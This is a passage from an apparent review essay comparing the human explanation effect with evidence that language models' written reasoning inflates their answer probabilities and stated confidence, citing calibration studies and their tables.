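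Students in the control group gave an average of 8.24. Those who had explained only a positive relationship gave 10.12, and those who had explained only a negative one gave 5.87. Explaining the absence of a relationship made little difference (8.10). The six groups that explained two possibilities averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, and none differed significantly from the control group. This was true regardless of the order of the explanations, and even when the second possibility was not the opposite of the first.

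These averages suggest that students did not split the difference. If they had, the results from the groups that gave one explanation imply an average of about 7.0 for students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship, and about 9.1 for those who explained a positive relationship and then no relationship. The actual averages were 8.24 and 8.38. Students did not retreat to the middle either, since their ratings stayed significantly above 7. When justifying their ratings, students who had given two explanations hedged about as often (27%) as those who had given one (23%).

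Their justifications fit the simulation account better. Students who explained two possibilities mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships, compared with 1.29 for those who explained one and 1.55 for the control group. They were just as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had.

Hirt and Markman also asked students how confident they were in their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 13, all groups averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, with no significant differences. This question measured how sure students were of their own estimates, which is different from how strongly they believed in the relationship. A student could move from rating the relationship strong to rating it weak and be equally sure of both ratings. A study that measured only this kind of confidence would have missed both the explanation effect and its removal. Koriat and colleagues instead asked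 for the probability that the chosen answer was right, which measures belief in the claim itself.

### Remembered facts and plausible alternatives

Explaining a second result might work simply by reminding people of facts on the other side. Hirt and Markman tested this with 548 students, who read about an upcoming match between two fictional high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Students explained a close or a convincing win by one team, and some then explained a second result. Some of them explained two wins by the same team that differed only in the margin. These students still remembered the match information selectively. Of the recalled facts that favoured one team, 69% favoured Medway among students who had explained two Medway wins, compared with 56% among those who had explained two Norwood wins. But the two groups' predictions did not differ significantly from each other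 or from the control group's.

This is hard to explain if people judge only by what they can recall. Among students who had given one explanation, those who recalled more facts in favour of a team also thought it more likely to win (average correlation 0.36). Among those who had explained two wins by the same team, the correlation was −0.11. Hirt and Markman conclude that the second task interrupted the line of thought begun by the first, as Koehler's account would suggest. The result is still puzzling, because these students had assumed the same winner both times. The conclusion also relies on finding no difference between groups, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

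The third study provided more direct evidence. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division of the National League. Most of them explained how the Montreal Expos could finish first, and some of this group then explained how another team could win. This time, the fans reported how confident they were in their predictions for the Expos.

| What fans explained | Chance that the Expos finish first | Confidence in prediction (0 to 13) | Predicted place, Expos | Predicted place, Phillies |
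|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 8.06 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Expos only | 69% | 9.53 | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 7.76 | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 7.98 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Expos, then a team they chose | 45% | 7.45 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 9.24 | 2.26 | 3.26 |

Explaining a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of the fan's own choice removed the effect of explaining an Expos win, but explaining a win by the Florida Marlins did not. The Marlins were in their first season, and fans in the control group expected them to finish last. More generally, the less plausible a fan found the alternative, the higher they still rated the Expos' chance of winning.

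The predictions for the Philadelphia Phillies are the best evidence for simulation. Fans who had explained a Cardinals or Cubs win did not rank those teams significantly higher than other fans did. Instead they ranked the Phillies higher, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

Considering an alternative can undo the effect of an explanation, but it doesn't give people knowledge they lack. In these studies, removing the bias means returning people to the control group's estimate, which may itself be wrong. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance of winning, and the Expos did not win. The students who read about firefighters believed on average that risk-taking helps, though the files did not support this, and a second explanation did not remove that belief.

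Hirt, Kardes and Markman repeated the finding about plausibility in 2004, this time with a basketball division. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that imagining a plausible alternative in basketball also made some participants less biased about American football and television sitcoms. This suggests that the exercise can put people in a frame of mind that carries over to other questions.

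Munnich and colleagues' own experiments are harder to interpret. They gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four psychological studies. Some participants also learned the results, some learned the results and read an explanation of them, and some got neither. The researchers expected people who knew more to rate the results as less surprising and more likely to replicate, but found little sign of either. Before giving their ratings, all participants explained how each study could have turned out differently. The researchers suspect that this step removed the bias from every group, but they could not check because no group skipped it.

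### Explaining possibilities one after another or together

In most of these experiments, people settle on one explanation before they consider another. Business consultants who use scenario planning prefer to have managers develop several explanations at once, so that none is favored because it came first. Litchfield and Fan compared the two approaches using a problem without answer choices. A manager at a fast-food chain complains that employees steal food, and participants have to say what is going wrong. Some participants gave one explanation. Others gave one, then imagined that it was wrong and gave another. The rest developed two good explanations together.

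In two experiments, with 204 and 219 students, those who gave two explanations were less willing to act without more information. Students who developed both explanations at the same time were more confident in the second than students who developed them one after the other, and no less confident in the first. This may be because the second group had to treat their first explanation as mistaken, which could have made the second feel like a fallback.

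In the first experiment, students who gave two explanations were more curious than those who gave one, in that they wanted to ask about a wider range of topics. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, which supplied more background material. Litchfield and Fan suggest that people with two good explanations may feel they already have plenty of information. In the first experiment, students who developed both explanations at the same time also wanted to ask fewer questions than those who developed them one after the other. Because the problem had no correct solution, the experiments cannot show which approach leads to better calibration.

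### When looking for alternatives backfires

Considering many alternatives can help less than considering a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think they would have predicted it. In their first experiment, 56 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated the probability of that result.

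Students who listed two ways gave the alternative a 45% chance on average. Those who had to list ten managed fewer than seven and gave it 24%. A control group that did not know the outcome and made no list gave it 55% on average.

In the second experiment, 79 students who knew the outcome estimated the probability they would have given it if they had not known. The average was 58% among students who made no list, 54% among those who listed two alternatives, and 68% among those who had to list ten. Students who did not know the outcome gave it 48%. The long list therefore increased hindsight bias, while the short one did not reduce it significantly. Students found the long list much harder, and the harder they found their task, the more likely they thought the outcome.

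Sanna and colleagues argue that people take the difficulty as a sign that there are few alternatives, just as listing many reasons for a reported outcome can make that outcome seem less likely. A related study, *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, produced the effect without a long list. In its second experiment, some participants contracted their brow muscles, as people do when they concentrate hard, while considering alternatives. They rated the known outcome as more likely than participants who did not contract their brows.

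Koriat and colleagues improved participants' calibration by having them list every reason they could find. They set no quota, and participants wrote only about three reasons per question, counting all four kinds. A person who stops when the reasons run out has less cause to notice a shortage than one who has filled only seven of ten lines. People who struggled to find a single contradicting reason also became better calibrated, so difficulty is not always harmful. Sieck and colleagues think the difficulty of finding reasons against a favoured answer may help explain why listing reasons has often failed to reduce overconfidence.

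The effect also depends on why people think the task is difficult. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve again increased hindsight bias, except among participants who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. Lack of knowledge is often the more accurate explanation when someone knows little about a subject, because failing to think of alternatives is then only weak evidence against them.

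## How a model's written reasoning raises the probability of its answer

In Koehler's account of the explanation effect, a person assumes that a possibility is true and never fully drops the assumption. A language model can show a similar effect for a simpler reason. It predicts each token from all the text before it, so written reasoning that supports 2005 makes "2005" a likely continuation, whether or not the date is right.

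### How earlier text changes the next token

Suppose that when gpt-oss-20b reached the words "maybe in" in its trace about John Mylopoulos, it gave 2005 a probability of 10%. If the software picks 2005, the text includes the year but not its probability. In training data, a sentence that proposes a year is usually followed by more about that year, so the model is likely to add a detail that fits 2005, such as a line on a CV. That detail then becomes part of the input too. By the time the model gives its answer, the text contains several details that support 2005 and little about any other year, so 2005 is much more probable than it was at the start.

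The same process makes reasoning useful when a model recalls a fact, such as the year Picasso died, and builds on it. But later predictions build on a guessed date in the same way as a remembered one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the harmful case as one in which repeated wrong answers in the text strengthen the model's association with the false outcome.

An early demonstration came from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college. More than 95% of the time, both models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any reasoning. They were often wrong, and then defended the wrong answer with false claims. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because 13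 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. When asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of the false claims therefore resulted from the answer the model had already given, since it could reject them when that answer was absent.

Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced errors sharply, to none on the senator questions and to 10% or less on the prime number questions. Reasoning models now reason before answering by default. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved snowballing, because a false statement early in the reasoning could lead to further errors just as a hasty "Yes" could.

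### One trace and the average over many

The token probability of an answer after a trace is p(answer | question, trace), the probability given both the question and that particular trace. But the model could have written many other traces. Averaging over them, with each weighted by how likely the model was to write it, gives a different quantity:

Average p(answer) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

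Suppose a model has five equally likely traces for a question about the year of an event. Two end on 1961, and the others end on 1966, 1969 and 1970. After each trace, the model gives that trace's own year a probability of 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three years. The average for 1961 is

(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.017 + 0.017 + 0.017) / 5 ≈ 0.39

A researcher who runs the model once may get 1961 with a confidence of 0.95, while another run may give 1970 with the same confidence. Only two traces in five end on 1961, so even if that year is correct, the model is right 40% of the time but 95% confident every time. Averaging each year's probability across the traces shows that they disagree, but not which year is true. If all five traces ended on the same false year, that year's average would be 0.95.

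The probability the model gives 1961 when it answers directly is a third quantity. It may differ from the average across traces, because the model has to produce the year without any intermediate text. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) explain that a coherent reasoner cannot predict, before reasoning, which way its belief in a claim will move, so its expected belief after reasoning equals its current belief. If the model in the example gave 1961 a probability of 0.39 when answering directly, it would meet this standard for 1961. It would still be badly overconfident after every trace, giving 0.95 to whichever year that trace had reached.

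He and colleagues used the standard to test models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about scientific papers. They found that a model's initial belief predicted how that belief would change, as models tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. Random error in the initial ratings cannot explain this result, because it would produce the opposite pattern through regression to the mean. However, a second model judged the strength of each belief from the text, so the study does not measure token probability. Its questions also required judgement about evidence more than recall of facts.

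*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) includes a factual question that shows how an answer's probability within one reasoning trace can differ from its average over many. The researchers took a response from GPT-3.5 and had the model complete it many times from each token. The share of these continuations that end in a given answer estimates that answer's average probability. The question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model then falsely placed Sara in the film the question asked about. Bigelow and colleagues put the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

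They found at least one such abrupt change in 32% of the questions they analysed from the same collection, although they analysed only about 30 questions per collection. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models, one of them a reasoning model. When they sampled hundreds of continuations from each point in the text, the answer probabilities stayed steady or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed suddenly at a few points. Most of the smaller fluctuations were sampling noise. If longer traces behave the same way, an answer's probability depends less on how much the model writes than on whether it has committed to an answer. The experiment doesn't settle whether they do, because the reasoning model's continuations were limited to 1,536 tokens.

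### Multiple-choice questions with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, made the most direct comparison of token probabilities with and without reasoning. They tested seven models on MMLU, a collection of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think through at least three steps first. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

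Reasoning raised both accuracy and average confidence in all seven models. Confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones, partly because confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room to rise. The wrong answers after reasoning also came from a different set of questions, since reasoning had corrected some of the original errors. Fu and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. This holds the answer fixed and ensures that the direct probability is for an answer the model gave. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for both sets of questions.

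| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
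| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five of the seven models. On questions where the model's chosen option stayed the same, ECE rose for all seven, and the Brier score rose for six and stayed level for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that reasoning text inflates the probability of an answer, at least in multiple-choice tests.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nevertheless became better calibrated overall. Their calibration worsened on questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged, so the improvement must come mainly from questions where it changed the answer. Most likely, these models had been confident in wrong direct answers, and reasoning corrected enough of them to outweigh the inflated confidence elsewhere. Reasoning can make such corrections on many MMLU questions because they involve calculation or several steps. A model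 that has never learned a date has no right answer to switch to, so this benefit should be much smaller for fabricated facts.

The results by subject are consistent with this. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers rose significantly. The largest increases were mostly in science, but "global facts", which mainly tests recall, was also among the top ten.

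Two of the study's examples suggest that confidence does not depend only on the argument in the trace. In one, the model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its trace described all four as symptoms, wrongly including the correct answer, a slow heartbeat. The model still chose that answer, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it answered directly. In the other example, a coherent but wrong argument led to a wrong answer with 94% probability, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The probability after a trace can therefore still carry some information about whether the answer is right.

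Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's token probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. When the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned, its accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% to 77%, but AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64, meaning its token probabilities became less useful for finding the remaining errors. AUROC also fell for Llama 3.1 8B, and on two other multiple-choice collections.

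Their results show a loss of ranking quality less clearly for open factual questions than for multiple-choice tests. The researchers tried eight methods of detecting false answers on three question-answering collections and one set of news summaries. Step-by-step prompts lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 combinations of model, prompt, method and data, or 57%. For perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, the result depended on how they graded the answers to questions. AUROC fell in 31 of 36 combinations when an answer had to match the reference wording, but in only 15 of 36 when it had to match the meaning.

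### Removing the answer from the trace

A rise in confidence after reasoning does not show which part of the trace caused it. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) investigated this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four models with and without step-by-step prompts on four image collections covering general knowledge, mathematics, university-level problems, and cat and dog breeds. They also compared one model with a version of it trained to reason.

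Token probabilities generally became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and collection. As one model reasoned through the mathematics questions, the probability of its eventual answer rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Fu and colleagues had found a larger rise for wrong answers, but in neither study did the increase reliably indicate that an answer was correct.

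Welch and colleagues attribute the increase to "implicit answer conditioning", in which the model settles on a conclusion in its trace before formally giving its answer. The more often the final answer appeared in a trace, the higher its token probability was, even among wrong answers. This correlation alone could mean that models repeat answers they were already confident in, so the researchers replaced every mention of the answer in the trace with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens.

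The next table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 0 when the ranking is no better than random.

| Text before the answer | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer blanked out | 0.475 | 0.200 |
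| Trace with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the general-knowledge questions, removing mentions of the answer restored nearly all the lost ranking quality, so those mentions caused most of the loss. The recovery was much smaller in mathematics, perhaps because the working can imply a number without stating it, and because blanking out parts of the working also removes useful information.

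In a more extreme test, the same model reasoned about and answered 200 mathematics questions over several rounds, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer rose to almost 1 and stayed there. Welch and colleagues interpret this as growing commitment to a repeated answer, with no gain in accuracy. A model's token probability after it reconsiders in the same conversation is therefore a poor check on its first answer.

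Longer traces, however, went with lower token probabilities, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. Models write more about harder questions, so this doesn't mean that making a model reason for longer would lower its confidence, but it does suggest that length alone does not cause the inflation.

Some of this should apply to text questions, because the calculation that makes a repeated answer more probable does not depend on an image, and the text-only studies also found higher confidence after reasoning. The effect may be smaller without images, though, since a trace can reach a firm conclusion about a picture that remains ambiguous. The general-knowledge collection is the closest to factual recall, but a model can fail on it by misreading the picture or lacking the fact. Qwen3-VL-8B's traces on those questions averaged only 49 tokens, so these results mostly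 concern turning reasoning on and are weak evidence about extending it to thousands of tokens.

### The lock-in model and its evidence

In June 2026, Hiremath and Hiremath proposed "hypothesis lock-in", a mathematical model of what happens as reasoning gets longer. Under this proposal, the language model first draws an initial hypothesis h₀, such as a year. It then writes each reasoning token based on the question, h₀ and the tokens so far. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence rating based on the whole text.

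The argument also requires that the share of tokens supporting h₀ grow, or at least not shrink, as the trace gets longer, and that confidence never fall as that share grows. Whether the answer is right must depend only on h₀, which later reasoning does not change. Under these assumptions, a larger reasoning budget raises confidence but does not change accuracy. When h₀ is wrong, the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) widens.

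The conclusion follows mainly because the assumptions rule out correction. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through. The Mylopoulos trace includes 2008 and 2004 as candidates before reaching 2005, and GPT-3.5 favoured Robin Tunney until the 34th token. Lock-in could still describe what happens after a model commits to an answer, but neither model had committed at the start.

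To test the idea, the researchers wrote 47 trap questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back, but 10 is a common mistake. Such questions test slips in reasoning more than fabricated facts. The researchers used instructions to set four reasoning budgets, from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches. They measured stated confidence, not token probability.

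Only 574 of 1,368 responses were valid answers to trap questions with a readable confidence rating. Unsure models may be less likely to give a clear number, so discarding the other responses could make the models look more confident than they were. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered only without reasoning, so the study has no data on how its calibration changes with reasoning budget. The next table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

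| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns cannot both be correct for the same answers. Overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel out underconfidence in another in the overall gap, but not in ECE, so

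ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

With heavy reasoning, ECE should therefore be at least 0.245, but the reported figure is 0.015. The same problem appears in every row. Averaging over the three runs at each budget would not remove it, because the inequality holds in each run. The researchers may have calculated the two measures on different sets of answers, or miscalculated one. They also write that the gap exceeds 0.25 at every budget, although it is slightly below that with light and heavy reasoning.

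Neither column supports the idea that longer reasoning makes this model more overconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath predicted that ECE would fall and then rise as the budget grew. Instead, it rose from 0.044 to 0.104 with light reasoning, then fell to 0.015 as reasoning lengthened. If the gap is the correct measure, heavy reasoning halved overconfidence compared with no reasoning. Average confidence was above 95% from the start and had little room to rise, while accuracy improved by 28 percentage points. The gap widened between light and medium reasoning, mainly because accuracy fell, but with only 47 questions this could be due to chance.

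The paper also proposes a stopping rule called CABStop. At regular intervals, the system compares the model's stated confidence with a separate estimate of its accuracy, such as how often five fresh continuations reach the same answer. If confidence exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance (the researchers suggest 0.10), the system stops the reasoning. The researchers did not test the rule, and they point out that it would miss wrong answers that all the continuations agree on.

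Another weakness of CABStop is that it returns the current answer with the same confidence rating that triggered the stop, so the user still receives the inflated number. On the trap questions, the average gap was already 0.493 before any reasoning, so an accurate estimate would often have stopped the model at the first check. The model could then have missed much of the improvement in accuracy that came with more reasoning.

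## How reasoning and its length change the confidence a model states

Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the token probability of that answer is usually close to 1, but the confidence the model states can be much lower. Experiments on stated confidence have given conflicting results about whether reasoning makes models more or less overconfident on factual questions. Some of these experiments compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, while others make the same model reason for longer.

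### Reasoning models and ordinary models

The most favourable evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families. All the models were of similar size, with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six collections. TriviaQA (trivia questions) and NonambigQA (factual questions with a single clear answer) mainly test recall. The other four are harder multiple-choice sets, two of them mathematical.

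Every model received the same instructions to reason step by step to an answer, assess it, and choose one of ten confidence bands. The ordinary models therefore wrote a chain of thought too, but the reasoning models' traces were longer and often considered other answers, backtracked or checked an earlier step.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had better expected calibration error (ECE), Brier score and AUROC than its counterpart in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows results for the two recall collections.

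| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.491 | 0.195 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.470 | 0.219 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.640 | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.570 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.511 | 0.302 |
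| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.452 | 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all four reasoning models in the table got fewer answers right than their ordinary counterparts, yet their ECE was lower. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. On that assumption, the reasoning models' average confidence was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary models, which is the opposite of what the explanation effect would predict.

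The reasoning models were still overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings more widely but rarely went below 55%, so it will be badly calibrated on facts it doesn't know, even if it does well on the rest.

The count of 33 needs some correction. Yoon and colleagues discuss three exceptions, all in AUROC, but the full results contain a fourth. R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on one of the mathematical sets (0.105 against 0.094). A larger problem is that the preprint lists identical scores, to three decimal places, for the reasoning model QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 on all six collections. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly. One set of figures is probably a copy of the other, so the table omits both.

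The duplication matters because Qwen3 is the only model in the study that can work in either mode, so comparing its two modes rules out differences in training. The researchers also tested it in a version of the experiment where models rated their confidence in words alone, and its figures there are not duplicates. With thinking, its ECE was 0.079 on TriviaQA and 0.246 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.169 and 0.370 without thinking. The advantage of the longer style of reasoning therefore doesn't depend on the suspect figures.

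### Confidence at successive points in a trace

To see when calibration improved, Yoon and colleagues compared the models' ratings at eleven points in each trace, from 0% to 100% of its length. They used the two recall collections, where accuracy changes little when reasoning stops early. The reasoning models' Brier scores on NonambigQA improved steadily as the trace went on. The ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written anything and worse by the end.

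This second result is closer to the explanation effect in people. An ordinary model's chain of thought usually goes directly to an answer, and it left these models slightly worse calibrated than no reasoning did. However, most of the trend lines fitted to the three measures for ordinary models were not statistically significant.

In one reasoning trace, R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence rating changed with the text it wrote. Asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, the model answered Cleisthenes at every point, which is correct. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes "also created the council of 500", fell when it mentioned Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Confidence was highest after the model wrote that it did not think it was mixing up any details.

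None of these steps checked anything outside the model. Writing down a remembered detail raised confidence, and in this case the detail was true. In its trace about John Mylopoulos, gpt-oss-20b also supported 2005 with details, at least one of which was false. The Cleisthenes trace suggests that false details would raise stated confidence too, since the model has no separate way to distinguish a real memory from an invented one once both are in the text.

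### What the trace has to contain

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of the trace improved calibration. They had GPT-4.1 remove one component at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, then gave the edited traces back to R1-Distill-Qwen for a new answer and confidence rating. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm pretty confident". In another, it kept only the text that directly supported the final answer, cutting every alternative and change of direction. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in all the edited versions.

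| Trace the model received | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the step that assesses confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt or confidence | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only text that supports the final answer | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
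| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

When only the supporting text was left in the trace, expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no trace. Telling the model to assess its confidence made little difference. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the parts of the trace that considered something other than the final answer.

The result resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding that people's calibration improved when they wrote a reason against their answer but not when they wrote a reason for it. It also limits how far the explanation effect applies to stated confidence. If one-sided reasoning inflated confidence, the supporting text should have made the model more overconfident than no trace did. On NonambigQA, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 69% with the full trace, 84% with the supporting text and 82% with no trace. The supporting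 text raised confidence by only two or three points, while accuracy rose by four. The model was already so confident without reasoning that a one-sided argument had little room to raise its confidence further.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of hedging, because cutting a trace down to its supporting text can remove both. One original trace, about the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant, mentions Sweden and Norway as possible answers and includes "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". The shortened version only connects the order with Denmark and gives that answer. Removing expressions of doubt alone produced about half of the rise in ECE, so up to half of the apparent effect of alternatives could come from removing words such as "maybe".

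Removing those words also improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then rated nearly every answer either 95% or 65%. Most answers rated 95% were right and most rated 65% were wrong, so the ratings ranked answers well even though both numbers were too high.

The style of reasoning seems to matter more than the special training. When Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, all three became better calibrated on both recall datasets. GLM-4 improved the most, with ECE falling from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The starting figures come from a two-step prompt that worked poorly for GLM-4, but its ECE with the examples was also lower than with the standard prompt, which gave 0.084 and 0.246. The models may have learned from the examples to consider alternatives, or may only have copied their tentative tone.

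The researchers added "Wait" to the end of finished reasoning traces to test whether exploring more alternatives would improve calibration. Calibration on NonambigQA did not reliably improve, and they concluded that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity.

### Questions that models mostly get wrong

Models answered roughly half or more of the questions in Yoon's recall collections correctly. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used harder questions, and their smaller reasoning models became more overconfident. They compared ordinary models with models that the company DeepSeek had trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a stronger model. They also tested models trained with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at practice problems. Every model reasoned step by step and gave its confidence as a percentage.

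Reasoning training greatly improved calibration on problems that require reasoning. On competition mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces got 66% right, compared with 10% for the ordinary Qwen2.5, and its ECE was 0.240 instead of 0.752. On the factual collections, SimpleQA (the source of the Mylopoulos question) and FreshQA (which includes questions with false premises), the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size, and the 14-billion-parameter ones were less accurate. All of them had a higher ECE than their ordinary counterparts, some only barely.

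The reasoning models also rarely admitted ignorance. Across the two collections, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the model trained on traces and 63 for the one with further reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the questions that both the ordinary and the reasoning models attempted.

| Questions that both kinds of model attempted | Ordinary | Trained on reasoning traces | With reinforcement learning |
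|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters: accuracy | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 14 billion parameters: ECE | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| 32 billion parameters: accuracy | 17.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| 32 billion parameters: ECE | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | 27.5% | – | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: ECE | 0.496 | – | 0.317 |

At 32 billion parameters, the ordinary model and the one trained on traces were equally accurate, so the trace-trained model's higher expected calibration error (ECE) means that it stated about five points more confidence. Reinforcement learning removed most of that increase. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and less confident than DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart.

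The questions that only the reasoning models attempted are the closest in this study to requests for facts a model doesn't know. On the questions that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had declined, the model trained on traces was right 3.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. On the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined, DeepSeek-R1 was right 11.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.371, which implies an average confidence of about 48%. That is still far too high, but it would at least give a reader reason to doubt the answer.

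These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because the models also had different training. Qwen2.5 went through general training in how to behave as an assistant, which may have taught it to decline, while the model trained on traces started from a version without it. Zeng and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed the opposite pattern on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's creators found that o1 declined more questions than the non-reasoning GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

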